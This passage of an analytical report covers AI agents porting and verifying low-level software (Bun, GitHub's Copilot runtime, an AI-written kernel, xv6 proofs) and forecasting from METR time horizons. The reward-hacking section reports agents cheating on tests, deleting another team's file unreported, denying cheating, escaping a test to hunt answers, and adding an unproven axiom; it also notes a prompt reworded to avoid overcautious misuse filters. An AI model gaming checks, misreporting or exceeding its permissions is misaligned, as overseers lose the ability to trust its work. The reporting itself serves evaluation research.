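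Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to the Rust version of Bun in June, two months before that version's general release. Willison checked this by searching the text in the tool's executable, where he found the number of a Bun version that was not yet public.

More faults appeared after the general release, Bun 1.4.0, in August. Sumner's release notes from two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), list 202 fixed issues and label at least nine as regressions, things that had worked before 1.4.0 and then stopped working. For instance, network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could fail too early, and some downloads lost their last part. The port probably did not cause all nine. One concerned the conversion of arrays to text, which Bun's JavaScript engine handles, and that engine is a separate C++ program that the agents did not translate. Bun's announcement of version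 1.4 also reports over 2,900 fixed issues and many new features since 1.3, any of which could have broken something.

Bun's notes for the next version, 1.4.2, describe two more regressions, both introduced in 1.4.1. One was in the tool that combines a project's files, which could give two variables the same name. The combined program usually failed to load, but sometimes it ran and calculated wrong values. The mistake came from an ordinary update made months after the port, and 60,000 tests did not prevent it.

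### GitHub's more gradual rewrite

For decades programmers considered complete rewrites a classic blunder, partly because of a 2000 essay by Joel Spolsky. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed the economics of rewrites and lists recent examples from Shopify, X, Discord and GitHub.

GitHub's rewrite is the largest with published figures besides Bun's. GitHub replaced the TypeScript software that runs its Copilot coding agent with 800,000 lines of Rust in daily use, by the count in Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). The work took about 14.5 weeks. Sumner had rejected a gradual port of Bun because it would have required temporary code to connect the old and new parts, but GitHub chose a gradual port. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the engineers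 replaced one part at a time, connected old and new code through an interface called N-API, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Users could therefore find faults in the early parts before the later ones existed.

Jovanović (2026) recounts in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that news reports credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 worth of tokens. According to Engineer's Codex, the engineer drove most of the work but had a team supporting him. People also reviewed the code, though they can't have studied all of it closely. The 128 batches of changes averaged about 6,250 lines each, and one person would have had to read 11,000 lines every working day to cover everything.

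| Project | Lines of Rust | Duration | Cost of model calls | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's C compiler | 100,000 | 2 weeks | $20,000 | 20 cents |
| Bun | 1,009,000 | 11 days | $165,000 | 16 cents |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | 800,000 | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | 15 cents |

The costs per line are surprisingly close, even though the projects used different models and methods. They exclude salaries and computers, and the number of lines doesn't measure a program's value. But the figures suggest that token costs are no longer the main obstacle for a company that wants to replace a large low-level program.

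GitHub's rewrite is weaker evidence about low-level skill than Bun's, because a program that coordinates a language model and its tools can be written in Rust without much contact with hardware or difficult memory management. The same is probably true of the runtime for Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how engineers moved that runtime from Python to Rust while customers were using the product.

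### A Windows-like kernel in 38 minutes

A kernel is closer to the machine, dividing the processor's time between programs, managing memory and responding to signals from devices. In *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, Suiche (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote a small kernel in Rust, modelled on the Windows kernel. The post's narrator is an AI agent that calls Suiche "my human", so a model may have written much of the account as well as the kernel. Suiche also works for a company that builds security agents.

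Starting from an empty folder, the model wrote about 5,100 lines in 38 minutes of active work. The kernel started in QEMU, which can emulate a complete computer, and passed its own 14 tests. These covered basics such as whether a thread slept for at least the requested time. The model also corrected some of its own mistakes. For example, after a device interrupts the processor, a kernel has to tell the hardware that it has handled the interrupt. The model's code might have switched to another thread first, which could have frozen the system, but the model corrected the order before the kernel had ever run.

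This first version could not run any programs. Over the next eight days, Claude Opus 4.8 added that ability in 7,491 steps, compared with 197 for the original kernel. The result can load unmodified Windows drivers and run a few of Microsoft's small tools, such as the one that sorts lines of text. The Windows command prompt starts and exits, but cannot yet carry out arbitrary commands. The 38 minutes therefore covered only a small fraction of the work needed for even a very limited system.

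The post exaggerates when it describes the kernel as a problem with no earlier solution to copy. The model followed the structure and function names of Microsoft's kernel, and volunteers have been writing ReactOS, an open-source system compatible with Windows, since the 1990s. But neither was available as a Rust program, and it is still remarkable that the model produced within an hour a kernel that starts at all.

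Suiche distrusts the kernel mainly because everything else on a computer depends on it, so a single error can undermine the security of every program. Fable 5 also wrote the code faster than a person could review it. When asked what to do next, it identified the code that coordinates threads as the place "where kernels die" and suggested tools that search systematically for errors there. Faulty code can also happen to work in QEMU, so a successful start there is weak evidence that the kernel is correct.

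The original prompt asked for a "modern, secure" kernel. Suiche removed the word "secure" when he switched to Fable 5, whose misuse filters sometimes block harmless security work, so the prompt that produced the 38-minute kernel did not mention security.

Differences in checking may also explain why the projects used such different numbers of tokens per line. Fable 5 produced about 80 output tokens per line of the kernel, compared with about 680 for the Bun port and 1,400 for the C compiler. The comparison is rough because the models differ in how much they write, but most of the tokens in the larger projects evidently went into reviewing, testing and rewriting. At the compiler's rate, the kernel would have taken more than 17 times as many tokens.

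### Why these projects worked

In each of these projects, the agents could measure their progress without asking a person. They could compare the C compiler with GCC, compare Bun and Copilot with their earlier versions, and run real Windows programs on the kernel. Gergely thinks repeating Bun's success requires an expert who knows the code, an extremely good test suite and the willingness to spend a lot on tokens. He quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who considers the Bun port an "incredible deal" and says Fable works best on hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success.

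Some programmers dismiss the port because the agents had the old version to compare against. Dix (2026), in *The end of programming*, replies that this undersells the port, since AI can produce highly complex software for anyone who directs it properly and builds a good way to check it. He is right that the agents still had to write the million lines, but building the checks is a large part of the job. Bun's team had worked on the program for about five years before the port, and its tests recorded thousands of decisions about how the program should behave.

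Dix, who founded the company behind the database InfluxDB, had Fable build two new features without an earlier version, from a design he had discussed with it. One took 14 hours and the other 28. Both worked after some repairs, but he had not released either and wouldn't call them ready for customers. A model can therefore turn a description into a complex working program, as Musk imagines, though it does so by writing source code. It takes much longer to find out whether the program is good enough to sell.

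### Timing, hardware and age

Tests are weakest at finding faults that depend on timing. Suppose two threads each carry out ten steps, and the processor may switch between them after any step. The 20 steps can happen in 184,756 orders. If only one order causes a crash and all are equally likely, 1,000 test runs have about a 0.5% chance of finding it. Real programs have far more steps, and some orders are extremely rare until a computer is busy. Bun 1.4.2 fixed a crash that could happen only if a program shortened an array while another thread was looking for unused memory. Bun's engine is a mature program written mainly by people, so this is a general problem of low-level software, and agents that rely on tests are exposed to it too.

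Drivers, which let a kernel control a device, should be easier to write than kernels in one respect. Suiche points out that a driver can rely on a kernel that somebody else has made trustworthy. But a driver also has to match a physical device, which may respond late or differ from its manual. An agent can run thousands of tests an hour on an emulator, but it can't do that with a new network card unless somebody connects the card to a computer that the agent can restart when it freezes. The 900-line Arduino program that Ball described is encouraging because it ran on a real device, but Arduinos are cheap, common and very well documented.

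Translating an existing driver from C to Rust is much like the Bun port, because the old driver shows how to control the device. Agents should be able to do this long before they can write drivers for new chips. Suiche's kernel might help with the testing, since it can load real Windows drivers, record every request they make and deliberately fail some of them.

Firmware poses a further difficulty because it often has to fit into a fixed amount of memory. The closest example in these projects is the 16-bit start-up code for Linux. The agents got its behaviour right, but it was almost twice the allowed size, and 16 agents did not solve the problem in two weeks of work. Stronger models may well solve it now, but firmware writers face such limits all the time.

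Maintenance is the hardest thing to judge because these projects are so new. The Rust version of Bun is seven months old. Even Microsoft's experiment with a coding agent on the .NET runtime, which includes a compiler and a memory manager, only began in May 2025. Early signs are mixed. After two weeks, Carlini's agents were having increasing difficulty changing their own compiler, whereas Bun's team has kept adding features and releasing fixes.

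Sumner and Suiche are both planning for engineers who will read the source code years from now. Sumner kept the Rust code so close to the Zig original that anyone who understood one could understand the other. Suiche insists that people must be able to patch a kernel written by AI, because "the model wrote it" is no answer when somebody finds a security hole.

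## How low-level code is shown to be correct

The agents that wrote Anthropic's C compiler and ported Bun made thousands of mistakes, and the programs work because compilers, tests and reviewers caught most of them. The reliability of finished code therefore depends on how often the model makes mistakes and how many of them get past the checks. It is often easier to build better checks than a more accurate model.

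### A model with a checker

Claude Opus 5.5 edited small executables correctly 98.2% of the time, working from the bits alone. If a model makes each edit correctly with that probability and its errors are independent, the chance that 100 edits are all correct is 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 16%.

Now add a checker that accepts every correct edit, rejects a share *q* = 0.99 of the wrong ones, and makes the model try again after each rejection. On any attempt, the chance of a correct edit is *p*, and the chance of a wrong edit that gets through is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The error rate among accepted edits is therefore:

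(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)) = 0.00018 / 0.98218

About 1 in 5,500 edits is then wrong, so all 100 edits are correct about 98% of the time. Fewer than 2% of attempts need a retry, so retries add little work. Without the checker, the model would have to make about 100 times fewer errors to do as well.

Even a checker this good doesn't make a weak model reliable. If *p* is only 0.1, about one accepted edit in 12 is wrong, because the model produces many wrong edits for each correct one and the checker misses some of them. The model's error rate stops affecting correctness only when *q* is exactly 1, and then it affects only the number of attempts needed.

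Real errors are correlated. Claude's 43 failures with unsigned comparisons, for example, all contained the same mistake, and a test suite without an input below 16 would have accepted it every time. Suppose one task in 100 combines an error the model always makes with a gap in the tests. The chance that 100 edits are all correct then falls to about 36%, however often the model retries. The danger is greater when one model writes both the code and the tests, because it can put the same misunderstanding into both.

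### Tests and fuzzing

Testing every input is possible only for very small functions. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A computer running a billion tests per second can try them all in just over four seconds. If the function takes two such numbers, testing every input would take the same computer 585 years.

Testers therefore have to choose inputs. Fuzzing generates them automatically, usually at random, so they can include cases that nobody thought of. But it is difficult to know the right output for these inputs.

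Csmith, a fuzzer described in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), finds bugs in C compilers by comparing them with each other. It writes a random C program that prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of the program's variables. Several compilers translate the program, and a script runs each compiled version. If one checksum differs from the rest, the compiler used for that version is probably at fault. This works only if each program has a single correct result, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

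In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs in GCC, LLVM and commercial compilers. Every compiler they tested, including several that companies used for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which is enough to hold up a release. A version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255. Reading the bits of 255 as the signed number −1 gives the same result, so human experts had shipped an error very like Claude's.

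This is a useful baseline for AI-written code. Experts had developed these compilers for years and a huge number of people depended on them, yet their fixed test suites missed hundreds of bugs. Most programmers rarely noticed these bugs, because Csmith found them with programs that combine features of C in unusual ways. But Yang and colleagues warn that people who write kernels or embedded software use less-tested parts of the compilers more often and can run into such bugs quite frequently.

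In 2011, the programs Csmith generated contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion. Comparing compilers can't reveal a bug that they all share, and shared bugs might be more common if a model learned to write compilers from the code of GCC and LLVM. The method also needs a second implementation. If a model writes machine code from a description, there is nothing to compare it with unless another model writes a version too, and both versions might depart from the description in the same way.

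### Equivalence checking

An equivalence checker covers all inputs at once. The best-known one for compilers is Alive2. *Alive2 Part 1*, by Lopes and Regehr, describes it as checking one run of the compiler at a time. It compares a function in LLVM's intermediate representation before and after optimisation, and either proves that the optimised version is right or gives inputs for which it is wrong.

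To do this, Alive2 turns both versions into logical formulas about bits and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. For example, a compiler might replace 7*x* with 8*x* − *x*, using a shift of three places and a subtraction. The solver looks for a 32-bit *x* for which the two results differ, and it can prove that none exists without trying all 4.3 billion values. If the compiler had shifted by two places instead, the solver could return *x* = 1, for which the original gives 7 and the faulty version gives 3.

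A check for strict equivalence would reject many legitimate optimisations. Yang and colleagues mention that GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all replaced the test `(x+1)>x` with "true". In a processor, adding 1 to the largest signed 32-bit number gives the most negative one, so the original test would be false for that input. However, C leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, so the compiler may choose whichever result is convenient. Alive2 therefore checks for refinement, meaning that the new version does only what the rules allowed the old version to do.

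Machine code no longer contains this information. Every overflow has a definite result, and nothing in the file shows whether the programmer cared about it. A tool that starts from an executable, as Ghosh's kind of translation does, therefore has to preserve unintended behavior along with intended behavior.

Researchers found 47 new bugs when they ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite. But Alive2 checks loops only up to a set number of iterations, so it misses errors that first appear after that. It also can't check optimisations that work across several functions, and it stops at LLVM's intermediate representation, so a separate tool, arm-tv, checks the translation from there to AArch64.

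All these tools need a version of the program that people already trust, which Ghosh's kind of translation has and Musk's plan lacks. Under Musk's plan, equivalence checking could confirm that a model's second, faster binary matches its first, but not that the first was correct.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover loops of any length and can start from a specification instead of an older program. For a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to *n*, a test tries particular values of *n*, while a proof would show that the total after *k* rounds is *k*(*k* + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when the total and the formula both equal 0. If it is true after *k* rounds, the next round adds *k* + 1, which makes the total (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2, so it is still true. The formula therefore holds after any number of rounds.

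For real machine code, this proof would fail at first. If the total is a signed 32-bit number, it overflows when *n* reaches 65,536. The author would have to add the condition that *n* is at most 65,535, or fix the program. Tests with small values of *n* would not reveal the overflow.

People write such proofs with a proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly called Coq), Isabelle or Lean. A small core program checks every step, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives as landmark examples the verified compiler CompCert, whose proof is in Rocq, and seL4, a very small operating-system kernel with proofs of its behaviour and security in Isabelle.

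Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that a faulty C compiler could undermine seL4's proof, which at the time covered the source code but not the compiled program. A verified compiler such as CompCert helps close that gap.

Csmith provided an independent test of CompCert and found wrong-code errors only in parts of the compiler that the proof did not cover. The researchers then spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 and found no wrong-code errors, according to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). They found bugs in the central optimisation stage of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. This is some of the best evidence that proofs improve software in practice.

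Until recently, formally verifying code took too much work for nearly everyone. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) report that CompCert has been in development for about 20 years. They estimate that a single difficult lemma (an intermediate theorem) about concurrent software can take an expert hours or days to prove.

### A proof about a kernel's machine code

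In the autumn of 2026, two MIT researchers published a proof about the machine code of xv6, a small but complete operating system that MIT uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how AI agents running Claude Code wrote most of the proof. Because the proof covers properties of the finished executable, people who rely on the result don't have to trust the compiler, the assembler or the linker.

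The main theorem is about what appears on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the computer can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Mistakes in memory management, the disk driver or switching between programs could produce other output, so the proof has to rule them all out. It covers every order in which eight processor cores can carry out their steps, which excludes the timing faults that tests are poor at finding. It also covers power failures at any moment.

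The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or more than 180 per instruction. The project took 102 days and exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in `grep`, a search program that comes with it. One of the kernel bugs involved the instruction cache, where a processor keeps recently used code. RISC-V allows this cache to hold old contents after the underlying memory has changed. The kernel loaded new programs without clearing the cache, so a processor could have run leftover instructions from an earlier program. Tests would miss this bug on any machine that keeps its cache up to date.

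The researchers also found a bug in the official formal model of RISC-V processors, which the proof relies on. To test their extended model, they ran short programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated chip, and proved that the model allows every result they saw. The theorem doesn't apply to chips that reorder memory accesses more freely than the model allows.

This result supports one part of Musk's idea by showing that people can trust machine code without reading it or trusting the program that produced it. But the machine code still came from an ordinary compiler, and the researchers could read the source while planning the proof. Each time they recompiled the kernel, addresses and instructions changed, and an agent needed up to several hours to repair the proofs.

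The work also took a lot of human guidance. The researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The agents were good at proving a clearly stated property but bad at choosing useful abstractions. For the file system, they kept reasoning about individual bytes on the disk until the researchers made them define what a file and a directory were. Several times an agent spent days producing lemmas without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers threw the work away and started again.

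Agents could sometimes help each other when one got stuck. One agent had spent about two days revising a flawed design for the disk cache proofs. Two others reviewed the design about ten times over a few hours, and the first agent then finished the proof in roughly two hours.

### How well models write proofs

A few years ago, models were poor at writing such proofs. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation*, GPT-4 proved only 20% of a set of theorems from seL4, although nearly 40% of the theorems needed just a one-line proof.

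Kan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 whole lemmas and let it choose its own approach. After each attempt, Rocq either accepted the proof or returned the exact error, and the model could try up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the main parts of Iris, the logic for concurrent programs that the xv6 proof also builds on, and all 217 lemmas about the safety of Rust's standard libraries.

Retrying works so well here because the checker accepts almost no wrong proofs. A model that finds a proof in one attempt out of five would succeed within 30 independent attempts 99.9% of the time. But experts had already stated the lemmas and put them in a sensible order. Iris is also a public project more than ten years old, so the model's training data may include many of the original proofs.

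Writing a program together with its proof is harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 small software projects that the researchers had translated into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent had to write the missing functions and prove every specification in the project. The best agent fully solved 27 projects, and 10 were not fully solved by any model tested.

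| Test | What the model wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 theorems, GPT-4 | Proofs | 20% |
| Eight systems for Rocq, 2019 to 2026 | Proofs | 12% to 48%, on different sets |
| Iris, Claude Opus 4.7 | Proofs | 100% |
| Vericoding benchmark, Lean part, 2025 | Single programs with proofs | 27% |
| Vero, best agent | Whole projects with proofs | 63% |

The vericoding figure comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) and dates from the benchmark's release, so current models would probably do much better. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested models on the same tasks in three languages and found that they did best in Dafny, where a solver fills in many of the steps. They did worse in Lean and in Verus, a tool for proving things about Rust code. The lower Verus results are bad news for low-level software, since Verus is the only one of the three designed for it.

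In Vero, agents sometimes made their work easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. This is legitimate, but a simple algorithm is often slower, and people who want machine code from a model mostly want it for speed. On the hardest projects, agents tended to prove each specification separately rather than first proving lemmas that many of the proofs could use. They also rewrote functions in ways that broke proofs elsewhere in the project.

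### Proofs with millions of lines

The length of a proof is no longer much of an obstacle, and the best evidence for this comes from mathematics. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents produced about six billion tokens, which would cost $150,000 at Claude Opus 4.6's output price, slightly less than the Bun port cost.

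In a later experiment, 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to produce a proof one-seventh as long as the first, without a researcher directing them. They had some help from the first attempt, though. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists 60 statements for them to prove, along with the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas that the earlier agents had already proved.

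The company Axiom Math took on an even larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff and dozens of agents turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that in one case the published reasoning had a flaw and the team used a different argument.

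Agents working at the pace of the first Fermat proof would need less than two days to write as many lines as the xv6 proof contains, but the xv6 project took 102 days. The comparison is rough because the proofs use different languages and styles, but it suggests that most of the xv6 project's time went into working out what to prove. The Fermat agents started with a one-line goal and a published account of the whole argument, and software projects rarely have either.

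### Proving the wrong statement

A proof assistant can check that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement expresses what people want. One of Vero's example specifications, for a simple bank, requires that if an account doesn't exist yet, its balance after creation is zero. Suppose a programmer writes the account lookup function so that it always returns true, meaning the account exists. The condition is then never met, so the specification is vacuously true, which means it holds even if every new account starts with a million dollars. Ye and colleagues guard against this by requiring several overlapping specifications for each function.

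Something similar happened in the xv6 project. Agents had proved a theorem about surviving power failures, but it assumed that the disk went back to its original contents after every restart. It therefore covered none of the cases that matter, in which a failure interrupts a change to somebody's files. The agents had recorded the problem in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read it in full. They found out only when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished. The final theorem covers files that survive a restart.

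Even the corrected theorem lacks two guarantees that a customer might well expect after hearing only that the kernel was "proved correct". It limits what the computer may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a machine that froze on starting would satisfy it. The researchers rule this out by running the system. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that one program can't spy on another's data.

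Specifications can also be impossible to satisfy. Vero lets an agent submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, or that the reference program breaks it. These proofs exposed several errors that careful human reviewers had missed.

An independent program confirmed that the agents had proved Fermat's Last Theorem exactly as it is stated in Lean's main mathematical library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked whether an intermediate statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. The xv6 researchers relied on a final theorem about typed commands and visible output, which is much easier to judge than thousands of internal specifications. If an agent got an internal specification badly wrong, the proof of the final theorem would normally fail.

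### Passing the check without doing the task

Some wrong answers pass because an agent has found a way around the check, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Each model faced 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

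| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of ten honest runs in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 43% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | under 0.01% |

The figure for Gemini 4 Neon is from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others are from a Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column assumes runs are independent. Because the scenarios are designed to detect cheating, rates in everyday programming may be lower.

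Even a low rate of cheating matters, because a checker that catches 99% of honest mistakes may catch none of the cheats. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8% of its attempts and the checker misses every cheat. With the accuracy and the checker assumed earlier, the chance that 100 edits are all correct falls from 98% to about 43%. Making the model more accurate or adding more tests of the same kind would then hardly help.

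Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable safeguard. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. In July 2026, according to the Ukrainian report, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers.

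Proof assistants are much harder to fool than tests, but an agent can still change what it has to prove. When a bug in xv6 made one property impossible to prove, an agent altered the kernel and added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The agent hadn't noticed the bug, so this may not have been deliberate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich automatically list every axiom the final theorem depends on, which makes any added ones visible. Kan and colleagues block new axioms and unfinished proofs, and check that the agent hasn't dropped or changed a lemma.

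Vero's grader starts with a fresh version of the project and copies in only the parts the agent was allowed to write. It also checks for misuse of a Lean feature that makes the compiled program run different code from the function in the proof. An agent could use this feature to prove one program correct and deliver another. The xv6 proof isn't open to this because it is about the bytes the processor runs.

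## How trends are turned into dates

To turn recent progress into a date, a forecaster needs a measure of ability, an estimate of how fast that ability is growing, and the level it must reach for the forecast to be fulfilled. The most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and is expressed in hours of human work.

### The 50% time horizon

METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task is two hours long. METR then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

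*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the task length at which the chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed *h*, the 50% time horizon, as a measure of AI ability. A horizon of 12 hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

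The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
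| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Between December and February, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon barely changed. With error bars this wide, neither result means much by itself.

METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have reached a horizon of about one working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

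That is much faster than the original trend. For 2019 to 2025, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days, usually rounded up to seven months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. By early 2026, horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons* (2026). Tenfold growth means doubling every 3.6 months, so the faster pace seems to have held through 2026.

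### How solid the measurements are

The figures for how long people take are least reliable for the longest tasks, which now matter most. For the version of the test introduced in January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer, again with estimated times.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such problems matter. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally raises or lowers the whole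 trend without changing its slope. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short, and the slope would be wrong too.

A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made some earlier progress look more impressive than it was. It can't explain the fast growth of 2026, because the leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and above that length difficulty rises almost as METR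 assumes.

### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the calculation is short:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Suppose the present horizon is 16 hours and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours. The target is 125 times as long, which is about seven doublings (log₂ 125 ≈ 7). Seven doublings take 28 months at four months each, or 49 months at seven months each.

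If the present horizon is 40 hours, as in the November reports, the target is 50 times as long, or only 5.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, reaching it would take about 20 months, until July 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take until March 2030.

An error in the starting horizon shifts the forecast date much less than an error in the doubling time. If the true present horizon were 2.3 times shorter, the fast estimate would move back by only about four months. Even the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, covers only 3.5 doublings, or about a year at the fast rate. But an error in the doubling time affects every doubling between now and the target, so its effect grows with the length of the forecast. Over Ghosh's five years, the horizon would double almost 17 times at the fast rate, multiplying it by about 100,000. With a doubling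 time of seven months, it would double 8.6 times, multiplying it by about 380. By contrast, Musk's forecast of February 2026 left time for three doublings at most.

### Raising the bar from 50% to 99%

Few people would install an operating system from a supplier that succeeds half the time. To see what higher reliability costs, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

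*P* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

An agent succeeds half the time on tasks one horizon long, a quarter of the time on tasks two horizons long, and so on. For a 99% chance of success, the task length *t* can be at most *h* × log₂(1/0.99), or one sixty-ninth of the horizon *h*. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. To reach 99% on tasks of a given length, an agent needs a 50% horizon 69 times that length. This takes 6.1 more doublings after the 50% horizon first reaches that length, or 24 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 43 months if it doubles every seven.

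The published 80% horizons allow a rough test of this model, which predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. In METR's figures, it is a sixth for Claude Opus 4.5, slightly more than a sixth for GPT-5.2 and a tenth for Claude Opus 4.6. The predictions for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 fall within METR's error bars. For Claude Opus 4.6, the predicted 80% horizon is almost four hours, well above METR's upper limit of 170 minutes, although the 50% horizon used to calculate it is very uncertain.

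Ord has since changed his mind, and concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents are more likely to fail early in a task than late. They therefore do better than his first model suggests on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones. This makes high reliability harder to achieve, because 99% success is only possible on tasks far shorter than the horizon.

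*The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive calculator, includes a version by Hamilton that allows for this by raising *t*/*h* to a power κ before applying the half-life formula. Ord's original model has κ = 1, while Hamilton's estimates for leading models are about 0.6 to 0.9. With those estimates, the number of extra doublings, 6.1/κ, is between 6.8 and 10.2. Larger models fail less often, but κ doesn't change with size, so the gap between 50% and 99% reliability may not close as models improve.

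METR's own curve can also be extended to 99%, although nobody designed it for this. With the shape that fits GPT-5.2, the step from 50% to 99% takes 8 doublings, and with the shape that fits Claude Opus 4.6 it takes 11. The latter would give Claude Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of 19 seconds, compared with Ord's ten minutes. Both figures lie well outside the range that the 50% and 80% results can pin down. The following dates count from 20 November 2026, with a horizon of 40 hours at the start and 2,000-hour tasks as the target:

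| Success rate and model | Doublings | One every 3.6 months | One every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
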